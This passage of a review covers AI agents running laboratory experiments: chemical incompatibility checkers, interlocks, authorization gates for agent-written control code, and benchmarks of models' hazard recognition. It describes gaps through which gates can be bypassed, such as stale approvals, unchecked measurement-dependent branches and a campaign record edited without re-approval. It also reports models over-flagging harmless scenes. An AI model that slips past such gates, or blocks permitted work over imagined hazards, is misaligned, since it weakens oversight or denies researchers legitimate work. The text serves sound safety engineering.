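*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that a strict checker would have stopped. An AI agent proposed testing six oxidant systems, each at four strengths, to find which best turned p-toluidine into an azo compound, the type of molecule found in many dyes. Chemists reviewed the design, pipetted the mixtures by hand and left them on a shaker for 16 hours. The agent then ran the measurements within limits that a researcher had approved. Permanganate worked best, and no other oxidant produced more than about 8% as much product as the best permanganate well.

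Of the 28 wells, 24 combined p-toluidine with an oxidant, and the other four were controls. CAMEO's datasheet warns that p-toluidine "can react vigorously with oxidizing reagents". Software that enforced this warning as a rule would have blocked all 24 and left only the controls. The warning is accurate. CAMEO Chemicals' *Amines, Aromatic* describes permanganate turning aniline into azobenzene in alkaline solution, which is essentially the reaction the chemists wanted. In a storeroom, a reaction between two bottles is an accident and an unnecessary warning wastes only some shelf space, but in a laboratory the reaction is often the purpose of the experiment.

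The matrix can't take account of how little material was in the wells. A simple formula can. If no heat escapes, the mixture warms by the adiabatic temperature rise, which is the heat released per litre divided by the heat needed to warm a litre by one degree:

ΔT = heat of reaction × concentration ÷ volumetric heat capacity

Each well held 0.2 mL, with p-toluidine at 0.01 mol/L. Suppose that the reaction releases 500 kJ per mole of p-toluidine, a figure chosen for illustration, and that warming the liquid by 1 K takes 3.3 kJ per litre. The temperature then rises by 500 × 0.01 ÷ 3.3, or about 1.5 K. The matrix returns the same warning at 1 mol/L, where the rise would be about 150 K, enough to take the mixture from room temperature to well past its boiling point.

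The conclusion for the dilute wells doesn't depend much on the assumed heat, because even three times as much would warm them by less than 5 K. The strongest permanganate wells held four moles of permanganate for each mole of p-toluidine, so some permanganate could also have reacted with the solvent. If every mole of permanganate released 500 kJ, the rise would still be only about 6 K. The stock solution contained p-toluidine at 0.02 mol/L, so at 500 kJ per mole of p-toluidine, no pipetting command could make the intended reaction warm the liquid by more than about 3 K. A laboratory can therefore limit heating by loading the robot only with dilute stocks, as long as the people who prepare them get the concentration right.

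The hazard from gas also depends on quantity. The most concentrated hydrogen peroxide wells contained eight millionths of a mole of peroxide. If all of it had broken down, it would have released about 0.1 mL of oxygen into 1.8 mL of air space and raised the pressure in the sealed well by about 5%. At 100 times the concentration, the extra pressure would be about five atmospheres, which could burst the seal.

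A checker could therefore use the matrix to find suspect pairs and then calculate the heat and gas for the planned amounts. The calculation needs a heat of reaction, which the Worksheet doesn't supply. Johnson and Farr point users to CHETAH, a program that estimates it. If there is no estimate, the laboratory can assume a deliberately high figure. As with the limit on a cut-out, the agent shouldn't be able to choose this figure unchecked. The formula also covers only the reaction the user enters. If the heat sets off a second reaction, such as a product decomposing, the temperature can go much higher.

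Two other false alarms in the same experiment have less to do with quantity. After the 16 hours, the chemists added sodium thiosulfate, a reducing agent, to destroy the remaining oxidant. CAMEO Chemicals' *Oxidizing Agents, Strong* warns that reactions between strong oxidizers and known reducing agents are often explosive. But a checker that blocked this step would have prolonged the hazard by leaving the oxidant active in every well. The second false alarm comes from the product, an azo compound. CalPacLab's chart groups azo compounds with hydrazines, some of which are rocket fuels, and gives "Heat, Explosion" for the whole group with strong oxidizers. The azo compound in these wells is stable enough that the chemists made a separate batch as a reference sample.

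Liu and colleagues had no chemical incompatibility checker. Their software checks, which they describe as "operational rather than chemical", controlled which commands reached the measuring instrument but did not assess whether the proposed chemistry was dangerous. They suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to do that.

### How accurate are the checkers?

There seems to be no published miss rate or false-block rate for CAMEO, the Worksheet or the Chemical Safety Library. Johnson and Farr acknowledge that the Worksheet has a high false-positive rate and that critics complained of hazards that seemed nonsensical, but they don't give the rate. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these tools with language models on the same pairs of substances.

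The closest available number is a flag rate from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Hazardous Materials Car Placement in a Train Consist* (1992), which examined 102 hazardous goods and judged 1,210 of the 5,151 possible pairs incompatible, or 23%. At that rate, a robot carrying 20 equally hazardous reagents would have about 45 flagged pairs out of 190. If a waste bottle already held ten such substances and the pairs were independent, adding another would trigger at least one flag about 93% of the time. These figures suggest how often a checker might interrupt work, but not how often it would be right, because the rail study didn't test the mixtures.

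A useful accuracy test would have the checker and the language model judge mixtures from real laboratory plans, with their amounts, temperatures and order of addition, and then measure the heat and gas the mixtures produce on a small scale. A test that took its correct answers from CAMEO would be much easier to build, but CAMEO would score perfectly, and a model that had memorized CAMEO's pages in training would do nearly as well. Until someone runs a better test, Johnson and Farr's own advice is a reasonable guide. They say the Worksheet shouldn't be the sole source of safety data for a process, and that users should confirm an ambiguous warning with further literature, a thermodynamic calculation or an experiment.

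## How do permissives and authorization gates limit what an agent can do?

An incompatibility checker's warning prevents an accident only if something keeps the flagged command from reaching the instrument. Permissives and authorization gates can block the command. They also cover hazards unrelated to mixing chemicals, such as too much laser power or an open door.

### Permissives and trips

A permissive is a condition that must be true before an action can start, whereas a trip stops an action already under way. In an example from LibreTexts' *Permissive and Interlock Circuits*, a large furnace can't light its burners until switches confirm the fuel pressure, the air flow and the position of the access door, among other conditions. Once equipment is running, the controller normally ignores its permissives, according to *Process Permissives (PPERM)*, a manual from the industrial controller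 maker Rockwell Automation.

Suppose the stirred flask described earlier uses "stirrer running" only as a permissive, dosing takes an hour, and the stirrer fails after 20 minutes. The pump keeps going, and two thirds of the reagent ends up in unstirred liquid. To prevent this, the designer has to use the stirrer signal as a trip as well. Limiting the length of each command also helps. If the driver accepts at most six minutes of dosing per command, the controller checks the stirrer ten times in the hour, and a failure causes at most six minutes of unstirred dosing.

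Designers also have to decide what happens after a trip. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes the cooling plant of a large liquid-argon particle detector. Its software has "start interlocks", which are permissives, and two types of trip. A temporary stop lets the equipment restart automatically when the problem clears. A full stop, such as the one that shuts down the argon pumps if the vacuum fails, lasts until a person acknowledges it. Full stops suit agent-run equipment better, for the reason HSE gives against self-resetting trips. At ICARUS, expert users can also switch these interlocks on and off from the control screen, so an agent in such a plant shouldn't have an expert's account.

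A permissive can be more reliable than a trip made from the same parts. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, gives the example of a reactor that must be at a safe temperature before oxygen may enter. The oxygen valve is already closed and doesn't have to move for the permissive to work, so the designer can omit the valve's failure to close from the reliability calculation. In the heater example, the relay alone had a probability of failure on demand of 0.02. A permissive that only has to keep an already open relay from closing would avoid most of that failure probability. Kenexis still advises designers to treat a permissive as a full safety function if its purpose is to prevent an accident.

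### Allow-lists and deny-lists

A deny-list blocks only the items on it, while an allow-list blocks everything except the items on it. If somebody connects a new heater to the robot and forgets to update the list, the agent can use the heater without limits under a deny-list (a miss) and cannot use it at all under an allow-list (a false block).

The Coast Guard's rule that crews must keep an unlisted cargo away from all others works like an allow-list. An allow-list is usually the better choice for preventing accidents, but somebody has to maintain it. If researchers wait two days for each new entry, they will look for a way around the gate.

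### A gate for code that an agent writes

In June 2026, researchers at Duke University and the University of Maryland described a gate for trapped-ion experiments, which hold charged atoms in a vacuum chamber and manipulate them with lasers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own control programs instead of choosing from a library, and a bad program could damage the apparatus. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, explain how a program gets from the agent to the hardware:

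1. The agent sends its program to a proxy, which is software that stands between the agent and the control system. The agent's connection reaches only the proxy.
2. A code screen searches the program for forbidden instructions, such as those that run commands on the host computer. The screen is a deny-list.
3. A simulator on a separate computer runs the program with software models in place of the real devices, and records every hardware operation the program would perform.
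4. The proxy compares each operation, such as a voltage or a laser frequency, with limits that the operator has set for that device. A single value over its limit blocks the whole call.
5. If everything passes, the proxy issues a token, a digital permit for that exact call. Running the program uses up the token, so the agent can't use it twice or attach it to a different program.

No language model takes part in the decision, so the agent can't change the result by explaining why it needs a higher voltage. A person can also issue tokens, and must do so for sensitive operations such as switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions, which would lose all of them. Tokens issued by a person can allow repeated use, and the operator can revoke them.

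Wang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the gate treats devices that the operator hasn't listed. In their description of the gate, the proxy blocks any program that uses such a device and refers the program to a person, who can add limits or approve that one call. But in their summary of what the gate doesn't cover, they put unlisted channels out of scope and say that commands to them pass. Anyone copying the design should test this by sending a harmless command to an unlisted device.

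Approvals can also go out of date. The proxy stores a record of each program that has passed and issues a new token for an identical copy without simulating it again. If the operator sees a component running hot and cuts its power limit from 80% to 50%, a program approved that morning at 80% will still pass until the operator cancels the stored approval by hand. The researchers accept this because simulating every program again after each change would be too slow during routine tuning. A tool that scans stored files can also bypass the gate by running an agent-written program before any review. The researchers plan to fix this.

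The researchers barred the agent from using two especially hazardous devices. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, where it reacts with a trapped calcium ion to make the molecule under study. Commands to this valve appear in the simulation, and the operator has marked it as forbidden, so any program that uses it fails. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. Its power supply has a separate connection outside the control system, so its commands never appear in the simulation and a gate can't check them. The agent therefore has no connection to the oven. This protection is stronger because a mistake in the list of limits can't undo it, though somebody could later add a connection for convenience.

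The automatic check is valid only for programs whose hardware operations don't depend on measurements made during the run. The simulator has no real ions to measure, so it returns a fixed answer, such as zero photons from the light detector. Suppose a program contains the rule "if the count is above 10, raise the laser power". In the simulation the count is always zero, so the power never rises and the proxy finds nothing wrong. On the real apparatus the count might be 50, and the program would then raise the power even though the check never covered that step.

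Simulating every possible outcome works only for short programs. Twenty yes-or-no measurements can produce about a million paths, and a loop that repeats until a reading is good enough has no fixed number of steps. The code screen rejects programs when it detects such a loop, but it can miss the same logic written less directly.

The restriction caused the trapped-ion researchers little difficulty because their calibrations step through preset values. The agent reads the results after each run and writes a new program, which the gate then checks. The restriction would cause more difficulty in chemistry, where instructions such as "add acid until the pH reaches 7" and "heat until the sensor reads 80 °C" depend on measurements. An agent could split such procedures into short fixed steps, with a check before each one, but a reaction that can run away within a single step still needs a trip.

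### One approval for a whole campaign

The oxidant experiment at the University of Toronto, which Liu and colleagues reported in November 2026, relied on a broader approval. The agent chose which of the 28 wells to measure next, submitted each sample to an instrument that separates and identifies its components, and interpreted the results. It also drafted the limits, which covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the allowed wells and the maximum number of injections. A researcher approved these limits once and separately switched on a control that let the agent act, after which the agent needed no approval for individual injections. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, about eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results.

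Software still checked every request against the approved limits. A separate program on the instrument's computer checked that the method was on an allow-list and that the instrument was free. Of the agent's 465 tool calls in the main campaign, these checks refused or deferred 12:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
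| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on agent execution | 1 |
| The instrument's 20-run queue was full | 1 |

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Eleven prevented duplicate or clashing work. The twelfth stopped the agent from starting an injection before it had permission, and the agent posted the request for the researcher instead. The 12 refusals don't give a useful failure rate, since many of the 465 calls only read or analyzed data. None of the refused requests seems to have been dangerous. The campaign therefore shows that the gate can enforce administrative limits in real use, but not how often such a gate would miss a hazard.

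Each refusal came with an error message that gave the reason, and the agent adjusted its approach. *EAA* (2026) describes a similar use of range checks with agents for studying materials. A motor position outside its range produces an error, and the agent revises the command. Responding to errors this way makes agents more useful, but an agent refused at 85 °C may try 84 °C. Whoever sets a limit should therefore assume that the agent will work right up to it.

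About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The change did no harm, since the campaign then used exactly 20 injections, which the old limit allowed. But it shows that editing the record could change the approved limits without a new approval. The limit also didn't count 12 other injections, most of them made before the approval.

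A limit can also change how an agent works. When Liu and colleagues replayed the experiment with stored data and allowed eight or more injections, the agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. In a single replay with 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st. On equipment where each run carries some risk, a generous limit could therefore lead to more risk than the question requires.

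The system also had an emergency stop, which was never tested and was not used during the campaign. It withdraws the agent's permission to act and refuses new submissions but does not interrupt a running injection, so it works as a permissive and not as a trip. That is acceptable for an instrument that injects a fifth of a microlitre and finishes by itself in a few minutes. A furnace or a dosing pump would need a stop that acts on the equipment directly.

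### Other ways to set the boundary

Approvals can last longer than a campaign. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes control software for an X-ray beamline. When an outside program, which may be an agent, asks for access, the user has to approve the request, and the software rejects it if nobody answers in time. After approval, the program can act with that user's permissions for the rest of the session. Longer approvals interrupt people less often but make the laboratory depend more on fixed limits for individual commands.

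*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote recipes for a machine that deposits thin films in a vacuum chamber. Approval takes the form of a key with one of three levels. The lowest level lets an agent inspect the machine, the next lets it write and start recipes, and the highest adds direct commands to devices. The agent in the experiment had a middle-level key. Interlocks in the control software apply equally to the agent and to people at the control panel. Unlike the trapped-ion gate, this system does not issue a separate permit for each operation.

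*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the agent to predefined commands, such as "move to this position" or "dispense this volume". An engineer writes and reviews a driver for each machine that defines these commands. Before a command runs, software checks that it exists and that all its inputs are present, of the right type and within the allowed range. The agent can't rewrite a driver during an experiment, but it may help improve one between experiments if the new version goes through review.

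A short list of known commands is much easier to check than a program that could do almost anything, and checking it doesn't require a simulator. But the list limits the agent to operations the engineers foresaw. The trapped-ion agent could invent a new cooling sequence, for instance, while a PUDA agent can only combine existing commands. Commands that are acceptable individually can also be dangerous in combination. "Close the vent" and "heat to 150 °C" may both be within range, but together they could burst a vessel. Ren and colleagues state that PUDA doesn't guarantee that every possible command is safe, and they leave that to range checks, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval.

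Limits typed into a file can differ from what the equipment can do. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by having the agent read units and limits from the equipment. The agent ran a reactor in which reagents react under a lamp as they flow through tubing. The operator's table gave the light intensity as 0 to 100%, but the reactor's description listed only five settings, in steps of 25%, and the agent used those. Software on the robot's computer then checked each request against the same live information. Before any chemistry could begin, a technician also had to confirm on site that the vials were in the right places, because software limits cannot verify this.

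In another of their experiments, the agent mixed ethanol and a detergent to reach a target wetting angle. The campaign allowed up to 60% ethanol, but the robot could reach only about 50% with the available stock solutions. The campaign program recorded a mixture the robot could not make as a very bad result, and the optimizer then kept its next eight suggestions below 20% ethanol, away from the most promising region. The agent corrected the limit after the operator agreed. The error wasted only some experiments, but it shows that a wrong limit can distort an agent's later choices without stopping it.

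Limits read from the equipment cover what it can do, but usually not what is safe for its present contents. A hotplate might report a maximum of 300 °C, while the oil bath in the earlier example gives off flammable vapour at 200 °C. Somebody who knows what is in the bath still has to set a limit below 200 °C.

### What a gate can guarantee

The trapped-ion gate aims to guarantee only that no program drives a listed device past the limit its operator set. This guarantee is valuable because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment and covers programs nobody has seen before. It holds only if the simulator matches the hardware, every program goes through the gate, and the hardware operations don't depend on measurements made during the run.

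Even when all of that holds, the limits can be wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of several channels feeding one laser beam. If an optical part can take 100 mW and two channels each have a limit of 60 mW, every command can pass while the part receives 120 mW. The operator has to notice this and add a limit on the total.

Labels can also be wrong. Before the agent ran in the real chamber, one of the thin-film researchers found that the names of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the machine's configuration file. The software copy of the machine used the same file, so recipes written for it looked correct but would have opened the wrong valves on the real machine. Penkov and colleagues note that the safety layer had no way to detect this. The digital twin in VERID could produce the same kind of common-cause failure. The thin-film machine also had no defined safe state for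 a pause, so gas kept flowing when a fault paused a recipe, which could be serious with a flammable gas.

Passing a gate also doesn't show that an experiment makes sense. One of the agent's recipes passed the thin-film system's validator with no errors but produced mirrors whose repeating layers were about 20% too thick, because the agent had been given outdated calibration figures. The machine also once completed every step with no sample in the holder, and it had no sensor to detect that the sample was missing. In discussing the interlocks at the Large Hadron Collider, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) makes the more general point that satisfying one permit does not establish that every relevant safety condition has been met.

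## How well do AI models recognise laboratory hazards?

An interlock can enforce a temperature limit, but someone still has to notice when the limit is wrong for the solvent in use, and an AI model might be able to do that. In published tests, models usually answer correctly when a question points them to the danger. They do worse when they have to find the danger themselves, and often do worse when they have to find it in a picture. Almost all the scores are for models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

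### Choosing an answer and finding a hazard

LabSafety Bench, the best-known test, first circulated in 2024 and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios, which its developers turned into 3,128 open-ended tasks. In these tasks, a model must identify the hazards in a scenario or predict what an unsafe action would cause. The developers tested 19 models, which did better on the multiple-choice questions than on the open-ended tasks, and none scored above 70% at identifying hazards.

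Suppose a multiple-choice question asks what can happen if a stirrer stops while a pump keeps adding reagent, and one of the four options is "unreacted liquid collects and then reacts all at once". A model can pick that option because it sounds the most serious, and random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. In an open task, the model reads the whole procedure and has to identify stirrer failure as a risk without being asked about it. An agent planning an experiment has to do the same.

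The most common fault in the models' answers to LabSafety Bench was misplaced priorities. For instance, a model reviewing a plan to heat ether near an open flame might recommend gloves, goggles and a labelled waste bottle, and mention the flame last. A chemist reading the answer could still pick out the flame, but an agent that acts on the first item would take a minor precaution and then heat the ether near the flame.

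Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, compared the two kinds of question for a laboratory robot. They photographed 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood through the robot's four cameras. Then they gave 33 models 1,439 multiple-choice questions, and also asked them to list what was unsafe, rate the risk on a four-level scale and plan the robot's actions. People with laboratory training did the same. These are some of the results, published in March 2026:

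| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score (out of 100) | High-risk tasks rated too low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.7 | 51.6 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score. Multiple-choice results predicted safety scores poorly. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tied on the multiple-choice questions, but their safety scores were almost ten points apart.

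GPT-5.2's safety score of 53.7 is an average of ten measures, not the percentage of hazards it caught. Two of these measures are easier to interpret. GPT-5.2 named 70.4% of the unsafe factors on the experts' list, compared with 84.8% for the trained people. But only 41.8% of the factors it named were on the list, compared with 89.6% for the people. GPT-5.2 therefore differed from the experts more by adding hazards than by missing them.

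The scoring exaggerates that difference. When the experts listed no hazards in a scene, a model got full marks for finding hazards whatever it answered, and no marks for accuracy if it named any. Some of the extra hazards the models named may also have been real but too minor for the experts to list.

The last column of the table also needs careful interpretation. At the second-highest risk level, the robot should stop and alert somebody, and at the highest, it should refuse the task outright. A model that mistakes the highest level for the second-highest has rated the risk too low, but the robot would still stop. GPT-5.2 would therefore have gone ahead with at most a third of the high-risk tasks, and perhaps far fewer.

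Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 without the explicit safety rules in the prompt, and safety performance fell substantially. A published score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and a laboratory that writes its own prompt may get a different result.

A model used to check another model's plans may grade them leniently unless it has a good plan to compare them with. GPT-4o gave GPT-5.2's plans an average of 86.6 out of 100 for feasibility and safety, but only 50% passed when it had to compare them with the experts' own plans. The trained people's plans averaged 88.4, and 85.4% passed the comparison.

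### Hazards in pictures

A model can correctly identify a spill as dangerous when it is described in text and still fail to detect one in a picture. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) separated these two abilities in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*. Staging real hazards would have been unsafe, so they made artificial pictures from LabSafety Bench's scenarios. A language model turned each scenario into a scene graph, a structured list of the objects, their condition and how they relate to one another ("bottle, open, next to burner"). An image generator drew the scene from this list. The set has 1,207 pictures, 37.4% of which show a hazard.

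Seven models classified each scene as hazardous or not. They received the picture alone, the picture with an instruction to write their own scene graph first, or the original scene graph as text. The F1 scores below combine the share of hazards found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Picture only | Picture, own scene graph first | Original scene graph as text |
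|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly as good as the Gemini models with text but much worse with pictures, so its main weakness was in seeing the scene. However, the text made the task easier because each scene graph included only the key objects, which meant that whoever wrote it had already picked out most of what mattered. An agent that reads only a tidy protocol gets similar help as long as the bench matches the protocol.

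The Gemini scores are probably too high because Gemini 3 Pro also filtered the test pictures, rejecting 763 of the original 1,970. Chakraborty and colleagues found that some rejected pictures clearly showed the intended hazard, such as a torn glove, but the model had missed it. The filtering therefore tended to remove hazards that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't detect.

Given only pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90 on chemistry scenes but 0.74 on scenes with cryogenic liquids such as liquid nitrogen. One of the main dangers of liquid nitrogen is that the gas it gives off displaces the oxygen in a room, which an oxygen sensor can detect but a camera can't.

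Training can improve a model's ability to recognise hazards in pictures. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, to write a scene graph before deciding and to concentrate on the relevant part of the picture. Its score on held-out artificial pictures rose from 0.35 to 0.81, though it still missed 31% of the hazardous scenes. They also tested it on 21 real photographs from the web, 13 of them hazardous. The untrained model recognised one of the 13 and the trained model seven, with no false alarms on the other eight. The improvement is large, but 21 photographs are far too few to give a reliable rate.

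Models have particular trouble with glassware because it is transparent. In *LABSHIELD*, maps of which parts of an image influenced the models showed that they focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected clear containers. Sharper images helped, and cameras on the robot's wrists gave more useful detail about hazards than those farther away. *From Sensing to Reasoning*, a 2025 study of models as assistants in self-driving laboratories, found that GPT models were the best of those tested at detecting transparent vessels and counting objects, but open models small enough to run on a laptop matched or beat them in several practical reasoning tasks. No model exceeded 80% overall, though this score combines several skills, including checking whether equipment is ready and spotting impossible instructions, so it isn't a hazard-detection rate.

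### A monitor in a robotic laboratory

Researchers at the University of Liverpool built a camera system called Chemist Eye for a laboratory where three mobile robots work alongside people. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 88% at spotting possible hazards and 95% at deciding what the robots should do, although both figures apply more narrowly than these descriptions suggest.

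The 88% figure covers whether people are wearing a lab coat and whether they are upright or might have collapsed. It matches the average of the best scores on those two tasks, 86.1% for coats and 90.3% for posture. The system also detects fires, but it does this without the AI model, by comparing a thermal camera's readings at chosen spots with a fixed threshold, which was 55 °C in the tests. Chemist Eye doesn't assess chemicals, reactions or an agent's plans.

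The tests used recordings from the laboratory, with people posing without coats or on the floor. The researchers simulated the fires for safety. An earlier version of the paper, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025), gave a figure of about 97% for hazard detection. That is close to the best results on the first 400 images, for which the researchers had tried several ways of wording the questions. Changing only the wording raised the model LLaVA-Phi3's accuracy on lab coats from 71% to 97.5%. Scores fell when the researchers then added 900 images with up to three people, some partly hidden. Accuracy would probably change again in another laboratory with its own furniture and camera angles, quite possibly for the worse.

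The 95% comes from a different task, in which a model used a map to choose where to send the three robots after a simulated accident or fire. The best results were 19 successes in 20 trials, so the true success rate could be as low as about 75%. Most of the safety in these results came from a fixed rule, which had already drawn a safety zone around people and hazards and let the model choose only from positions outside it. When LLaVA-7B had the full list of positions instead, it succeeded in 3 of 20 fire trials, and its most common error was to put a robot too close to the fire.

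Munguia-Galeano and colleagues similarly conclude that these models "are not yet trustworthy for making autonomous safety-related decisions", though they see promise in using them to alert people. They tested small models, chosen partly because they can run offline, plus GPT-4o mini for moving the robots. Larger models might do considerably better, but speed would still matter, because checking posture in the harder images took 12 to 18 seconds and a solvent fire can spread in less time.

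### Alarms when nothing is wrong

Chemist Eye is one of the few systems with published error rates for harmless scenes. These come from the 900 harder images:

| | Person down, no alarm (%) | Person upright, false alarm (%) | Coat missing, no alarm (%) | Coat worn, false alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 1.7 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 23.3 | 11.0 |
| YOLOv8-pose | 36.7 | 2.3 | – | – |

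YOLOv8-pose is a conventional vision program that locates parts of the body. Its total accuracy for posture was 80.5%, about ten points below LLaVA-Phi3's, but it gave far fewer false alarms, so a laboratory can't choose between them from total accuracy alone. If a monitor using LLaVA-Phi3 checked one upright person once a minute for eight hours, its 17% false-alarm rate would produce about 82 false alarms. Many would come in runs, because a model that misclassifies a pose in one image will probably misclassify it in the next, but a researcher would still soon mute the speaker. YOLOv8-pose would give about 11 false alarms over the same period, but it would miss more than a third of the people on the floor.

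Chemist Eye also stops the robots when it classifies someone as not wearing a lab coat, so each false alarm interrupts work unnecessarily.

Most other tests provide little evidence about how models judge harmless work. Chakraborty and colleagues reviewed LabSafety Bench's scenarios, kept 394, and found that only 164 described something going wrong. The other 230 described work with potential risks, such as using a flammable solvent properly. Listing those risks is a sensible answer to a question about hazards, but it doesn't show whether the model would let the work proceed.

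The same researchers considered using GPT-5.2-Pro to check their pictures, but its verdicts agreed with people's only 21.3% of the time, against 63.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. It was too cautious. For example, it called a scene hazardous if it contained a biohazard waste container, although such containers are supposed to be there.

*LABSHIELD* includes harmless tasks, but its results tables show how often models overrated the risk only in high-risk tasks, where there is hardly any room to overrate it. The useful figure would be how often models refused or interrupted harmless tasks.

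A test can also reward a model for failing to do its task. *CAPSafe* (2026), which tests agents in physical settings but not specifically in laboratories, notes that a model may cause fewer hazards because it handles irrelevant objects instead of doing the task. It therefore compares models using a score that accounts for both safety and task completion. Laboratory tests could use a similar score and include harmless and dangerous plans in realistic proportions.

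Some models sometimes give no usable verdict. In the picture test, Llama 3.2 failed to answer in the required format for 58% of the pictures, and its F1 score excludes those answers. In a laboratory, the software would have to either allow or block a command when the model's answer is unreadable. Allowing it could let a hazard through, while blocking it would usually stop a safe command.

### Severe hazards and human checks

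An average score counts every missed hazard equally, whether it is an unlabelled bottle or a potential explosion. Suppose 100 test plans contain 95 minor hazards and five that could kill somebody. A model that misses all five deadly hazards scores 95%, the same as a model that misses five unlabelled bottles.

In *LABSHIELD*, GPT-5.2 had a slightly better safety score than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini rated 84.3% of the high-risk tasks correctly and GPT-5.2 only 67.1%. A laboratory that wanted to prevent serious accidents might reasonably prefer the smaller model, although the comparison seems to rest on only about 70 high-risk tasks. None of these tasks happened for real, and an accident that takes three unlikely conditions at once is hard to include in a test because someone has to think of it first. All these tests are also limited to a single scene or plan, so they can't show whether a model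 would act on the same knowledge ten hours into a run.

*LABSHIELD*'s comparison of AI models with trained people is valuable because both judged the same tasks. It may slightly overstate the people's performance, since experts with similar training wrote the reference answers. It also doesn't measure how people perform in the middle of the night, when an agent is most likely to be working without them.

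Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues against LabSafety Bench's use of 70% as a threshold for safe use, because a model that finds 70% of hazards can still help a person who finds 80%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). On the same assumption, adding the model cuts the misses of a tired person who finds half the hazards from 50% to 15%. Radpour argues that models' errors should differ from people's because models don't get tired or grow used to bad habits. The paper also notes that AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12% in one medical study.

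This is a fair objection to treating 70% as a pass mark, but the percentages are illustrations, and the result depends on which hazards the model catches. If it finds only 30% of the ones the person overlooks, the pair misses 14% of all hazards. That could easily happen with a clear liquid in a clear flask, which is hard for both to see. Sun and colleagues had people and models judge the same tasks, so their data could show how often both miss the same hazards, but they report only separate scores.

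Radpour's calculation also assumes that a person is checking. In an unattended run, the 80% no longer applies, leaving the model's 30% miss rate unless an interlock or another fixed safeguard covers the hazard. Radpour treats a false alarm as a minor inconvenience, which is reasonable for one alarm but not for 80 a day.

### Newer models

The strongest models in these tests, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025. Tests published later in 2026 often used the same generation or an older one. *CAPSafe*, from October, includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026), from July, tested five models, including GPT-4o from 2024, on 60 scenarios made up of sensor readings and their safety thresholds. It was also meant to include Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Google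 withdrew the model before the experiments ran.

There seem to be no published laboratory-hazard scores for models released in the second half of 2026. These results also don't include Claude Opus 4.8, the model used by the agent behind the trapped-ion gate described earlier. Newer models are much more capable in general and would very likely score higher, especially on questions that depend on chemical knowledge or accurate image reading.

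It is less certain that newer models would judge severity better. GPT-5.2's safety score in *LABSHIELD* was 12 points higher than GPT-4o's, but it rated 32.9% of high-risk tasks too low, compared with 28.6% for GPT-4o. With about 70 such tasks, the difference is three tasks and could be due to chance, so there was no clear improvement. Sun and colleagues conclude that models which reason step by step before answering underestimate risk less often. The results in their table are mixed, since the reasoning model o3 rated 45.7% of the high-risk tasks too low, far more than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

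A laboratory that wants to know how well its current model recognises hazards will have to run its own test. It could take plans its agent has already written, have chemists mark the dangerous ones without seeing the model's answers, and then count separately the dangerous plans the model missed and the safe ones it blocked. The model should get the same prompt, camera images and logs as it would during an experiment. The laboratory would need to repeat the test whenever the provider replaces the model, which at the present pace may be several times a year.

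## Does a model act on what it knows while an experiment is running?

Most hazard tests prompt a model to identify dangers, but during an experiment the agent has to notice a danger unprompted and interrupt its own task, such as finishing a calibration or filling a plate of vials. *LabGuard* (2026) notes that safety studies of models that control robots typically have the model judge a goal or plan before anything runs. Some hazards appear only later. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) points out that a correct procedure can become unsafe if, for example, the next step starts before a hot instrument has cooled.

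### The same questions during and after a run

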